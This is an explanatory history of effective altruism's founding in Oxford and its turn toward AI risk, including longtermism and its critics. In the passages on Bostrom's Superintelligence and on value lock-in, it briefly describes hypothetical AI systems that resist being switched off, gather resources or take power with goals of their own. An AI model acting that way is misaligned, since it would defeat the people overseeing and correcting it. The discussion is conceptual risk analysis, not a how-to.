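# Effective altruism in Oxford and its turn toward AI risk

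## How Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism began in Oxford

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most, and then doing it. The name also refers to the movement around the project. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill (2019) divides the project into an intellectual half, working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and a practical half, acting on the answer. His definition provisionally counts everyone's wellbeing equally and leaves open how much anyone has to give up. MacAskill wrote as an insider who had helped set up three of the movement's organisations. Between 2009 and 2012 he, his fellow philosopher Toby Ord and a circle of Oxford students founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities,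 then the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and then the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an umbrella charity for the other two.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time; strong longtermism holds that this is the most important consideration in our main choices. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. In 2009, the founders' public case was about poverty and had little to do with the far future. It started from an argument made in 1972.

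### From a drowning child to a pledge

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer published "Famine, Affluence and Morality" in 1972, partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh. Most of us think that if we walked past a child drowning in a shallow pond, we would have to wade in, even if it ruined a nice suit. Singer's explanation is that we ought to relieve someone's extreme suffering if we can do so with little sacrifice. This principle applies regardless of distance, so if the price of the suit would save a child in another country, we are just as obliged to give the money. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a morally important difference between the two children, such as how near they are or how many other people could help.

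In 2005, as a graduate student at Oxford, Ord chose an essay question on whether we ought to forgo a luxury whenever doing so could save a life. In a 2016 keynote with MacAskill on the movement's history, he recalled that the answer seemed an obvious yes, until he saw that the same choice would keep recurring and might rule out every luxury he would ever want. After reading Singer and the American philosopher Peter Unger, he committed to giving away most of his income over his life.

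Ord added a way to live with Singer's conclusion. In *Toby Ord*, a BBC profile from December 2010, he said he used to agonise in the supermarket over whether to buy the more expensive cereal, and had decided that this would lead to a nervous breakdown. He thought it better to decide once how much to live on and give away the rest. He also had a theoretical reason to favour a pledge, which is a long-term commitment. *Giving What We Can*, a University of Oxford case study of the research behind the society, reports that Ord had argued in a paper first drafted in 2006 that people who judge conduct by its consequences should mainly assess such commitments, not single acts.

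Ord's arithmetic survives because Arepo (2009), in *An even more ambitious pledge*, copied it onto Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Ord had gone through every annual report of the Fred Hollows Foundation, a charity that treats cataract blindness in poor countries, and added up its income to the day it cured its millionth patient. The total came to £24 million after inflation, or £24 a person. He then looked up academic salaries, which suggested an average of £40,000 a year between the ages of 30 and 65, and supposed that he would go on living much as he had as a student, on about £10,000 after tax:

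- £40,000 less £11,016 (which tax reduces to £10,000) leaves about £29,000 a year to give
- £29,000 × 35 years = £1,015,000
- £1,015,000 ÷ £24 = about 42,000 people cured of blindness

Ord thought £24 was cautious, since it included the cost of setting up clinics and lens factories, and the charity quoted £10. But even £24 was probably far too low. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, later estimated very roughly that cataract surgery costs $1,000 for each severe visual impairment reversed. A million pounds was worth about $1.67 million when Inside Higher Ed's *Practicing What He Preaches* (2009) reported Ord's pledge, so at GiveWell's price the same career of giving would help about 1,700 people, a twenty-fifth of the original figure. This makes less difference to the moral argument than one might expect, because Ord had also written that he would give up the extras to cure even one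 person.

### Losing 99 per cent

Ord's calculation assumed that the money went to a good charity. He later wrote about the effects of choosing badly in an essay for the Center for Global Development, a policy research organisation. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) claims that a health budget spent without regard to cost-effectiveness (the good done per pound or dollar) can easily lose 99 per cent or more of the good it could have done.

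To compare illnesses, he uses disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which add the years of life lost to a condition to the years lived with it multiplied by a severity weight. If someone dies five years early after ten years of deafness, and deafness has a weight of 33.3 per cent, the loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333), or 8.33 DALYs.

Ord compared ways to spend a budget for HIV and AIDS, using figures from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 compendium. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, an illness that marks the onset of AIDS, does the least good per dollar. Antiretroviral drugs do about 50 times as much, and preventing transmission from mother to child does five times as much as the drugs. Condom distribution does about twice as much as that, and education for high-risk groups such as sex workers about twice as much again. That makes education about 1,400 times as effective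 as the surgery, so spending the whole budget on surgery would achieve less than 0.1 per cent of the possible benefit. Across all 108 interventions in the compendium, the best is about 15,000 times as effective as the worst. Ord admits that these are only estimates, but even if the best were ten times less effective than estimated and the worst ten times more, the best would still be 150 times as effective.

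The essay's most famous comparison has not held up well. Ord compared the roughly $40,000 cost of training a guide dog and its owner in the United States with an operation for trachoma, an eye infection, at under $20 per patient "cured", so the price of one dog could cure more than 2,000 people. GiveWell (2009) had already pointed out that an operation is not the same as a case of blindness averted, and estimated that it took 6 to 20 successful surgeries to avert one case. After *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017) raised the problem again, Singer, who had repeated the example in a TED talk, conceded that he should have said "preventing" instead of "curing". Bernadette Young, a specialist in infectious diseases and Ord's wife, thought $100 was a reasonable estimate of the cost of preventing one case. Singer was willing to assume that the price of a dog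 would prevent only 40 cases. Even then, buying the dog forgoes 97.5 per cent of the benefit, so the essay's general claim survives in a weaker form. By the time of *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, effective altruists had mostly stopped using the comparison.

A more basic complaint is that calculations like these leave out politics. MacAskill calls this the most common criticism, and quotes the philosopher Brian Leiter, who says that "most human misery has systemic causes, which charity never addresses". Leiter thinks the money should go to political reform. MacAskill replies that effective altruism is open to any cause and almost any means, so if political reform would do the most good, effective altruists should back it. He adds that they often do, and lists grants for work on migration, criminal justice and land use. Ord's draft pledge of 2009 already let members give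 to groups working on trade or "high level advocacy".

I think it is fair to separate two complaints here.

MacAskill's reply answers the charge that effective altruism rules out politics. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that people who like to count will come to favor whatever is easy to count. The examples Ord used to win people over in 2009 were eye operations and vaccines, whose results are easy to count. MacAskill responds that some political campaigns look neglected because they have almost no chance of success. That may be true, but it has to be shown for each campaign.

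### The graveyard meeting and the launch

Ord had wanted an organisation since 2006, when people began asking to join him, and he spent the next few years trying out the idea on people in Oxford. In the spring of 2009, a couple of weeks after handing in his doctoral thesis, he received an email suggesting that he meet a graduate student named William Crouch, who later took the surname MacAskill. MacAskill had spent the previous summer fundraising for the aid charity Care International, and it bothered him that few of the many academics who accepted Singer's argument acted on it. His supervisor had told him to talk to Ord.

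Ord and MacAskill met in a graveyard at MacAskill's college. The meeting was supposed to last an hour but lasted five. Ord talked about intestinal worms, measuring health in years of life, and existential risk. When he reached existential risk, MacAskill thought he was "literally insane". Ord won him over because he was already giving money away on a student's income. This is the founders' own account, told to a friendly audience seven years later, but it is clear enough that MacAskill dropped his other projects to work on the new society.

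The draft pledge committed members to give at least 10 per cent of their earnings, until retirement, to whichever organisations could best use it to fight poverty in the developing world. Ord chose a tenth because it was a round figure with a long history, and because nearly everyone in a rich country could afford it. This was also his answer to the objection that Singer's argument demands too much. He held that people had a strong obligation to give something but would not say how much, and told the BBC, "We're not saying that if you don't join up you're a bad person." Some people agreed with him but still put off giving, including one Oxford ethicist who wrote on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. He had no especially good reply to Ord's arguments and promised at least £10,000 a year, starting once his commitments to his children were complete.

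Ord, MacAskill and Young launched Giving What We Can with 23 members. According to the organisation, these included Singer and the development economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* dates the launch to December 2009, while Giving What We Can and the university's case study date it to November. November looks right, since Inside Higher Ed reported Ord's pledge on the 16th of that month.

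Journalists were interested but kept telling Ord that nobody would really do it. Giving What We Can says that within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million, nearly all of it from money they expected to earn over the coming decades. In his own first year, Ord gave £10,000 from his earnings and £15,000 from savings, and then cut his yearly allowance from £20,000 to £18,000.

### Careers advice and an umbrella charity

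Pledging a tenth of one's salary raises the question of which job to take. Ord and MacAskill had discussed career choice from the start, and in February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, a Balliol student, quietly started High Impact Careers. According to 80,000 Hours, Todd had taken the pledge after hearing Ord give a talk. The project was briefly called 70,000 Hours, then became 80,000 Hours, the number of hours in a working life of 40 years, at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week.

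80,000 Hours based its early advice on a question that careers advisers seldom asked: what would happen if someone else took the job? If a graduate turned down a job at an aid charity, the charity would hire the runner-up, who might do it nearly as well, so by taking the job she adds only the difference between their work. If she went into banking instead and gave away half her pay, almost the whole donation would be her doing, because the runner-up for the bank job would probably have kept the money. This argument for earning to give depends on guesses, chiefly that charities have plenty of good applicants and that the bank job does little harm.

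According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the movement's organisations began to play down earning to give around 2015, partly because billionaires had brought in large sums and skilled people had become scarcer than money. MacAskill reports that 80,000 Hours came to think it had promoted the idea too heavily, and that it recommended the path to only about 15 per cent of altruistic graduates with a wide choice of careers. By then, Sam Bankman-Fried, the future founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was among those who had taken up the idea.

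Volunteers ran both Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and by August 2011 they wanted paid staff. They needed a charity to hire them, and it made sense to set up one for both groups. The charity needed a name, as did the people involved, who had been using "super-hardcore do-gooder" as a joke. MacAskill dates the vote to 3 December 2011 and lists 17 voters, including himself, Ord and Todd. "Rational altruism" and "strategic altruism" both had supporters, but Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) won. The founders intended the organisation to be a legal shell with no public role, and Ord later remarked that in naming it they had ended up naming the movement. CEA became a company and then a registered charity in 2012, and Giving What We Can took on full-time staff that summer.

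The group spent its first summer in the only space it could find, a balcony about four metres by ten above the medieval dining hall of Exeter College. In *The history of 80,000 Hours*, Todd remembers about 200 people eating below at every lunch and dinner. The group later moved to a tiny room behind an estate agent's, where a visiting donor began by asking if this was legal.

The three organisations have since separated. Giving What We Can had 11,539 members in 2026 and has been a UK charity separate from CEA since 2024. 80,000 Hours works from London through its own company and now focuses on risks from AI. CEA still has its headquarters in Oxford, where it runs conferences and supports local groups. The charity first registered under CEA's name became Effective Ventures in 2022, and CEA continued as a project within it.

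### What came from Oxford, and what did not

The founders had teachers at Oxford who took these questions seriously. Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the last century, supervised Ord's doctorate and later took the pledge himself. John Broome, an economist turned philosopher who had written on how to weigh lives and wellbeing, supervised both Ord and MacAskill. Balliol College, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research institute at the university, helped with administration and hosted events. The early groups also depended on students from the colleges, who had time to spare and could live cheaply.

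Much of the rest of effective altruism came from outside Oxford. Development economists had been running randomised trials of aid programmes since the 1990s. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, founded GiveWell in the United States in 2007 and published their first recommendations a year before Giving What We Can existed. The rationalists, a community devoted to clearer thinking, gathered around two blogs, Overcoming Bias from 2006 and LessWrong from 2009. One of their leading writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007. Ord, who was working at the Future of Humanity Institute at the time, knew the bloggers and by his own account told them about GiveWell. They took to it at once and debated the best charities on the same blogs where they were already debating existential risk.

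## How AI risk became a leading concern, and the part played by the Future of Humanity Institute

The argument for putting existential risk ahead of poverty was already in print when the bloggers took it up. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, published a short paper called "Astronomical Waste". It was about settling space and did not single out AI, but effective altruists later relied heavily on its reasoning.

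### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom began by estimating how many people could exist. If an average star could support 10 billion people, our local supercluster of galaxies, with about 10 trillion stars, could support 10²³. Each century of delay in settling it would forgo roughly that many lives, or more than 10 trillion a second. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to have a reason to speed up technological progress.

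Bostrom concluded instead that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If the future could last a billion years, starting it 10 million years late would lose 1 per cent of it, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain the same amount. If the future could last longer, cutting the risk would be worth more than avoiding that delay.

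This argument works only if extra happy lives make the world better. Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who are alive or will be born anyway. In their view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. That is terrible, but he thought it was similar in scale to the harm from poverty and disease. He thought such people would have no easy way to choose between these causes, unless they might live to see space settled.

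Ten years later, Nick Beckstead based his doctoral thesis on a broader version of the argument. He wrote it at Rutgers University in New Jersey, but Bostrom and Broome commented on early chapters and MacAskill read every one. By that summer Beckstead was a trustee of CEA and had just joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*.

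In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) relies on four assumptions:

- The value of history is the sum of the values of its periods.
- A period with good things in it is better than an empty one.
- It does not matter when something happens.
- A gamble is worth its expected value, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

Economists often reject the third assumption and discount the future. Beckstead answers with an example from Parfit. Someone leaves broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the injury at 10 years would count as more than a hundred times worse than the one at 110, which is hard to believe.

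Beckstead then gives humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Multiplying these gives a one in 10,000 chance of surviving for 100 trillion years, and the calculation's expected future of 10 billion years comes entirely from that scenario. Lowering existential risk by one in a million would therefore add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Making the present century go twice as well would add the equivalent of one century, so the small reduction in risk is a hundred times better.

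Beckstead was less sure than Bostrom about what to do next. He thought that better values or institutions might also last, and that ordinary good deeds have ripple effects. A child cured of blindness, for example, grows up to help others. This reasoning did not always favour the charities that Giving What We Can had started with. Beckstead suggested that saving lives in poor countries might have much smaller ripple effects than saving lives in rich ones. He wrote that he did not have great confidence in his thesis and did not claim that others should, though he thought the vast majority of thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

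### Long shots and seat belts

If we multiply value by probability, a large enough benefit outweighs any certain one, however unlikely it is. Beckstead called the extreme version of this "fanaticism", the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than the certainty of a finite good. He spent two chapters on the problem and found that rejecting fanaticism meant giving up other principles that seemed obvious. He had no solution, and proposed that we keep using our inconsistent principles, but "tastefully".

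In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They regard this problem as one of the most plausible ways for their case to fail.

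Their first reply is that caution can also look unreasonable. A series of gambles might start with a modest benefit for certain, with each later gamble offering a slightly lower chance of a far bigger prize. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last has to refuse one of the steps in between, however large the prize for taking it.

Greaves and MacAskill's second reply is that the probabilities are not so tiny. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, which is ten times higher. This reply is stronger for governments and very large foundations than for ordinary donors. Someone who gives $10,000 has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing such a catastrophe,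 and Greaves and MacAskill concede that this may be too small. The 1 in 100,000 figure is also a judgement, backed by far less evidence than an estimate for bednets.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. He offered these as rough orders of magnitude. Others working on the same problem thought AI much less dangerous, with one estimate between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Ord's estimates counter the objection that the risk is tiny, but a risk can be large even if any one person can do little about it. They also make the argument depend less on the far future, because a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone would be an emergency even for people who care only about those alive today. Their main question would be whether Ord's estimate is right.

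In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord found that some changes had lowered the risk from AI and others had raised it. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems were game-playing agents with no information about human values. Language models had since replaced them. These were trained on an enormous amount of text about how people treat each other, so the difficulty was now to get them to act on those values. They were not inherently agents, although Ord expected people to turn them into agents, as companies since have. But the race to build advanced AI had spread in 2023 from a few laboratories to the largest companies on Earth, which raised the risk.

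### One chapter of another book

Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and one of Oxford's biggest donors. The first grant was for three years. Anders Sandberg, who joined in January 2006, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he calls neither unbiased nor complete. According to the report, FHI began with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union funded that work. AI was one topic among several at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where Yudkowsky spoke.

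In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing because machines that could improve themselves raised more problems than he had expected, and he eventually wrote the whole book about them. An early manuscript circulated at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

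Much of the case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rests on two ideas that FHI researchers had already set out in papers. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, so we cannot assume that an intelligent machine will be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that machines with very different goals would have some of the same subgoals, such as gathering resources and stopping anyone from switching them off. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no malice toward people but can use the atoms in their bodies to further that goal.

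The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk later gave money to FHI. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on how governments and companies should handle AI, and it became the institute's largest team.

### Shared people, offices and money

FHI and effective altruism were often hard to separate. Ord worked at FHI while he was setting up Giving What We Can. FHI and CEA jointly ran the Global Priorities Project, which advised on how to rank policies and deal with dangerous new technologies. "Unprecedented Technological Risks", a 2014 report, had seven authors, including Bostrom, Ord, Beckstead and MacAskill. Five years earlier, MacAskill had thought Ord insane for worrying about such risks. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre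 in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, later published MacAskill's paper with Greaves.

For most of its life FHI had rooms in Littlegate House, an unlovely office building in the middle of Oxford that it shared with the Uehiro Centre. In 2021 it moved to Trajan House, on the edge of the city, where CEA and similar charities also worked. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, granted Effective Ventures £1.5 million for the space that FHI shared with other longtermist groups. (The funder's main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and it now calls itself Coefficient Giving.)

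Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. By comparison, the sums Sandberg lists from FHI's main funders before about 2016 total a little over £4 million. With the new money, FHI no longer had to take on less relevant research to pay its bills, and it grew to about 40 staff.

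### How far the movement moved

Members' opinions changed less than this history might suggest. In the first community survey, in 2014, 71 per cent of effective altruists supported work on global poverty, and 54 per cent supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". People could choose as many causes as they liked, so the results don't show which they put first. The EA Forum's history describes the later growth in support for long-term causes as slight. In the 2019 survey, 22 per cent said they had switched to these causes since joining.

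Funding moved further toward long-term causes. Before 2014, GiveWell funded only global health and development. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's work, then spent more and more on existential risk, but long-term causes still received only 34.3 per cent of the movement's funding in 2022. A few very rich donors can shift that share, and in 2022 they included the founder of FTX.

One explanation for the change is that Oxford philosophers argued people into it, but their arguments about extinction don't point to AI in particular. Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons*, in 1984, by claiming that the worst thing about human extinction would be the loss of everything still to come. Bostrom and Beckstead turned that claim into a ranking of causes. When Beckstead wanted to show that we could reduce existential risk, he mentioned asteroid tracking, bunkers and disease surveillance.

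The rationalists in California better explain the choice of AI. Yudkowsky was warning about it well before most philosophers were interested, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found in California, came fourth among charities in the 2014 survey, behind three that GiveWell recommended. But the Californian and Oxford influences were connected, since Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew, began as a project of FHI.

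The funders' choices explain the size of the turn toward AI risk better than its direction. The funders cannot have started it, because FHI was hiring AI safety researchers by 2011, when most of its money came from Martin's school at Oxford. They made the work possible on a much larger scale, and they took advice from the same small group of people. Beckstead, for example, left FHI for Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw much of the research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, according to the EA Forum's article on him. Machine learning also advanced in the 2010s at a pace that surprised even people in the field, which made a worry that had sounded like science fiction easier to take seriously.

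### The closure of FHI and what remains in Oxford

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Much of the £13.3 million was still unspent, so the institute did not close for lack of money.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's staff joked about a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it had taken to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Tom Ough describes a more serious case in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for FHI to expand its Covid forecasts to the whole world, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept,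 and the expansion never happened. Ough was writing for *Asterisk*, a magazine that Open Philanthropy funds, but he gives FHI's critics a good hearing.

Some of those critics had worked at FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty was left with the monthly bills. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's ideas and criticised his management. He thought Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also admits in his report that FHI did not invest enough in those relations.

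In January 2023 Bostrom apologised publicly for an email he sent to a mailing list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended and investigated him, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. By Bostrom's account, it also said that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email cannot explain the freeze, which came more than two years before the email became public.

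The university has said only that it regularly reviews how to organise its research. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and did more conventional academic work, outlasted FHI. This suggests the faculty objected more to FHI's way of working than to its subject.

Parts of FHI carried on elsewhere. Dafoe's team had already left the university in 2021 and become the Centre for the Governance of AI. 80,000 Hours, by then in London, decided in 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI. In Oxford, MacAskill works at Forethought, a small research group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. Ord is a senior researcher at the AI Governance Initiative in the university's Oxford Martin School, which paid for FHI's first years. In July 2026 he recorded an interview with Rob Wiblin on 14 mistakes people make when predicting the arrival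 of human-level AI.

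## What We Owe the Future and its critics

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which presented the case for longtermism to a general audience. He defended a weaker claim than he and Greaves had in their paper on strong longtermism, and allowed that people may still care more about their families and contemporaries than about strangers in the distant future.

*What We Owe the Future* received unusual publicity for a philosophy book. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander joked that if the point of a book is its publicity campaign, MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. Reich and Manuali, in *The Long Long Long Run*, mention the cover of Time and a profile in The New Yorker, and ask whether MacAskill had compromised the logic of his argument to make it palatable. Other reviewers' opinions varied widely. A City Journal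 survey of the reviews quotes the Guardian's "thrilling perspective for humanity" and the philosopher Regina Rini's verdict, "more clever than wise". FTX went bankrupt three months after publication, and reporters' questions to MacAskill then shifted away from the book.

### Eighty trillion people

MacAskill's argument has three premises: future people matter, there could be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. He supports the first with a version of Parfit's broken glass example and a story about Atlantis. If we discovered that our waste was poisoning the people of a civilisation on the seabed, we would owe them some consideration, even though they had never done anything for us. He thinks we owe the same consideration to people who are not yet alive.

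The second premise rests on a short sum. MacAskill gives its inputs in *What We Owe the Future*, a summary for the Next Big Idea Club. Our species is about 300,000 years old and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which leaves 700,000. That is 10,000 lifetimes of 70 years. With eight billion people alive throughout, 80 trillion are still to come, or 10,000 for each person alive now. (At today's life expectancy of 73, the total is 77 trillion.)

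The comparison with other mammals is rough. In their paper, Greaves and MacAskill estimated that a typical mammal species would last only a little over 200,000 more years, which would cut the total to about 23 trillion. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, his Boston Review essay on the book, the philosopher Kieran Setiya assumes the population falls to a tenth of its present size and still gets 8 trillion. Future people outnumber us on any of these figures. The calculation assumes that we last that long, an assumption that later drew criticism.

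### Electricity and neckties

To judge whether an action matters in the long run, MacAskill multiplies three quantities. Significance is how much value a state of affairs adds per year while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time due to the action. It is 1 if the state of affairs would never have come about otherwise, and 0 if the action makes no difference to how long it lasts.

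MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put this formally. If an action adds ΔV to the value of something and ΔT to its duration, for a total duration of T, then

significance × persistence × contingency = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T) = ΔV

In their example, something would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. The action makes it exist in all four periods instead of only the middle two. Persistence is 4, contingency is ½, and significance is 4.5, the average value of the two added periods. The product is 9, which equals the total value of the added periods, 1 + 8.

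MacAskill's main historical case is the abolition of slavery. Abolition was plainly significant, since about three in four people worldwide were in some form of forced labour in the late 1700s, and fewer than one in a hundred are now. It is less certain to last than it looks, because slavery had almost disappeared from England and France by the end of the twelfth century, and both countries later became slave traders on a massive scale.

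Contingency is the disputed part. Suppose that abolition lasts 1,000 years. If it would have come a century later without the campaigners, its contingency is 0.1 and they deserve credit for 100 years of it. If slavery would otherwise have lasted all 1,000 years, they deserve credit for the full period. MacAskill asks whether abolition was like electricity, which people were more or less bound to use once they had the idea, or like the necktie, which spread almost everywhere but could easily not have. He argues that economic forces did not make abolition inevitable and that changing moral attitudes were a major cause. He admits that the evidence is thin, because abolition happened in a single wave and we can't rerun history.

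Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects sharply to this history. MacAskill singles out Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker campaigner, but does not mention Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the slave revolt in Haiti. He treats revolts mainly as encouraging or holding back moral change. If revolt, war and payments to slaveowners were major causes of abolition, then it depended less on the moral campaigners, and they are a weaker model for activists today.

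### Locking in values

If a world government had permanently fixed its values in 1700, slavery might still be legal. MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for cases where one set of values becomes dominant and stays so for a very long time. In the past, rulers died and their successors held different values. Advanced AI could remove that source of change, because software can copy itself exactly and need not age. A dictator could hand power to AI systems that have the dictator's goals, or AI systems could take power with goals of their own.

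Lock-in differs from extinction because civilisation survives, in a form that may be good or terrible and that nobody can easily change. MacAskill therefore thinks it is a mistake to group AI takeover with other extinction risks. Some takeovers would leave humans alive, and even if one did not, AI agents would carry on a civilisation of their own. He calls it an open question how good that civilisation would be.

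In an endnote, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover this century by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, at around 3 per cent. This was well below Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from AI. MacAskill was more worried about technological stagnation than most people who worked on AI risk. He considered stagnation the most likely path for the century, at 35 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for faster-than-exponential growth.

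### Whether extra people make the world better

Like Bostrom's argument, MacAskill's case for preventing extinction depends on the claim that it is good to create happy people. Setiya denies that this claim follows from valuing people who exist. He thinks we should be glad of someone's existence once they are born, but we need not have thought beforehand that the world would be better with them in it. He finds it natural to think that a disaster that kills 99 per cent of us is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, while MacAskill thinks the second is far worse. The reviewer in City Journal asks how adding something good, without adding anything bad, could fail to be an improvement. This mostly restates the disagreement, because Setiya does not accept that we have a reason to create a life just because it would be good.

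MacAskill holds that a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good. This view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of wonderful lives, some far larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

An argument of Parfit's kind has two steps. It begins with 10 people whose lives are each worth 100. In the first step, their lives improve to 101 each, and 1,000 people are added whose lives are worth 1. This looks like an improvement because nobody is worse off. In the second step, wellbeing is shared equally and the total increases slightly, so that all 1,010 people have lives worth 2. This also looks like an improvement, because the result is fairer and the average has risen from 1.99. But if both steps are improvements, a population of 1,010 people with drab lives is better than one of 10 people with wonderful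 lives.

MacAskill considers the premises nearly indisputable and is inclined to accept the conclusion. Someone who is more confident that the conclusion is false than that the premises are all true can instead reject a premise, though it is hard to choose which.

Setiya's objection weakens the worry about lock-in much less. If people will exist in 2500 whatever we do, it matters whether they live under a tyranny, even to someone who sees no value in adding people.

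### What anyone can predict

Many reviewers doubted that we can foresee the effects of our actions over centuries, let alone a million years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney built two simple models of how the predictable effects of an action fade with time. He found that longtermism holds up well if we maximise expected value and are willing to rely on minuscule chances of enormous benefits. On some plausible views of the world, though, the case for longtermism depends on those chances, which raises the problem of fanaticism again.

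MacAskill gives examples of people who set out to influence the distant future and succeeded. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions to pay it out over 200 years, and by 1990 the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. But we seldom hear about the people who tried and failed. His climate change example is stronger. Under a medium-low emissions scenario, the sea would be 10 to 20 metres higher in ten thousand years, and we can predict this because it depends on physics.

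Changes in values are harder to predict. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) points out in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that when a few Londoners began campaigning against the slave trade in the late 1780s, nobody could have predicted how fast their movement would spread. This complicates MacAskill's third premise, because the more contingent history is, the more difference an activist can make, but the harder it is to know what that difference will be.

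MacAskill advises people who are unsure how to improve the long-term future to do things that would help in many possible futures, keep their options open and learn more. This is sensible, but people who have never heard of longtermism would give much the same advice.

### Thorstad's arithmetic

David Thorstad criticized longtermism while working at the Global Priorities Institute, the movement's academic base. He granted longtermists most of their ethics for the sake of argument but disputed their calculations.

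In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad begins with a model in which each century is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century is worth v/r on average, or the value of five centuries when the risk is 20 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises our chance of surviving it by f × r. The value of the cut is f × r × v/r, or f × v. The level of risk cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century.

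Beckstead's figures were much larger because he allowed for a small chance of an extremely long future. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries is about two in ten billion. People who think the danger is very high therefore have to explain why it will soon pass. If the risk stays at 20 per cent for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 16 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut adds about a tenth of a century.

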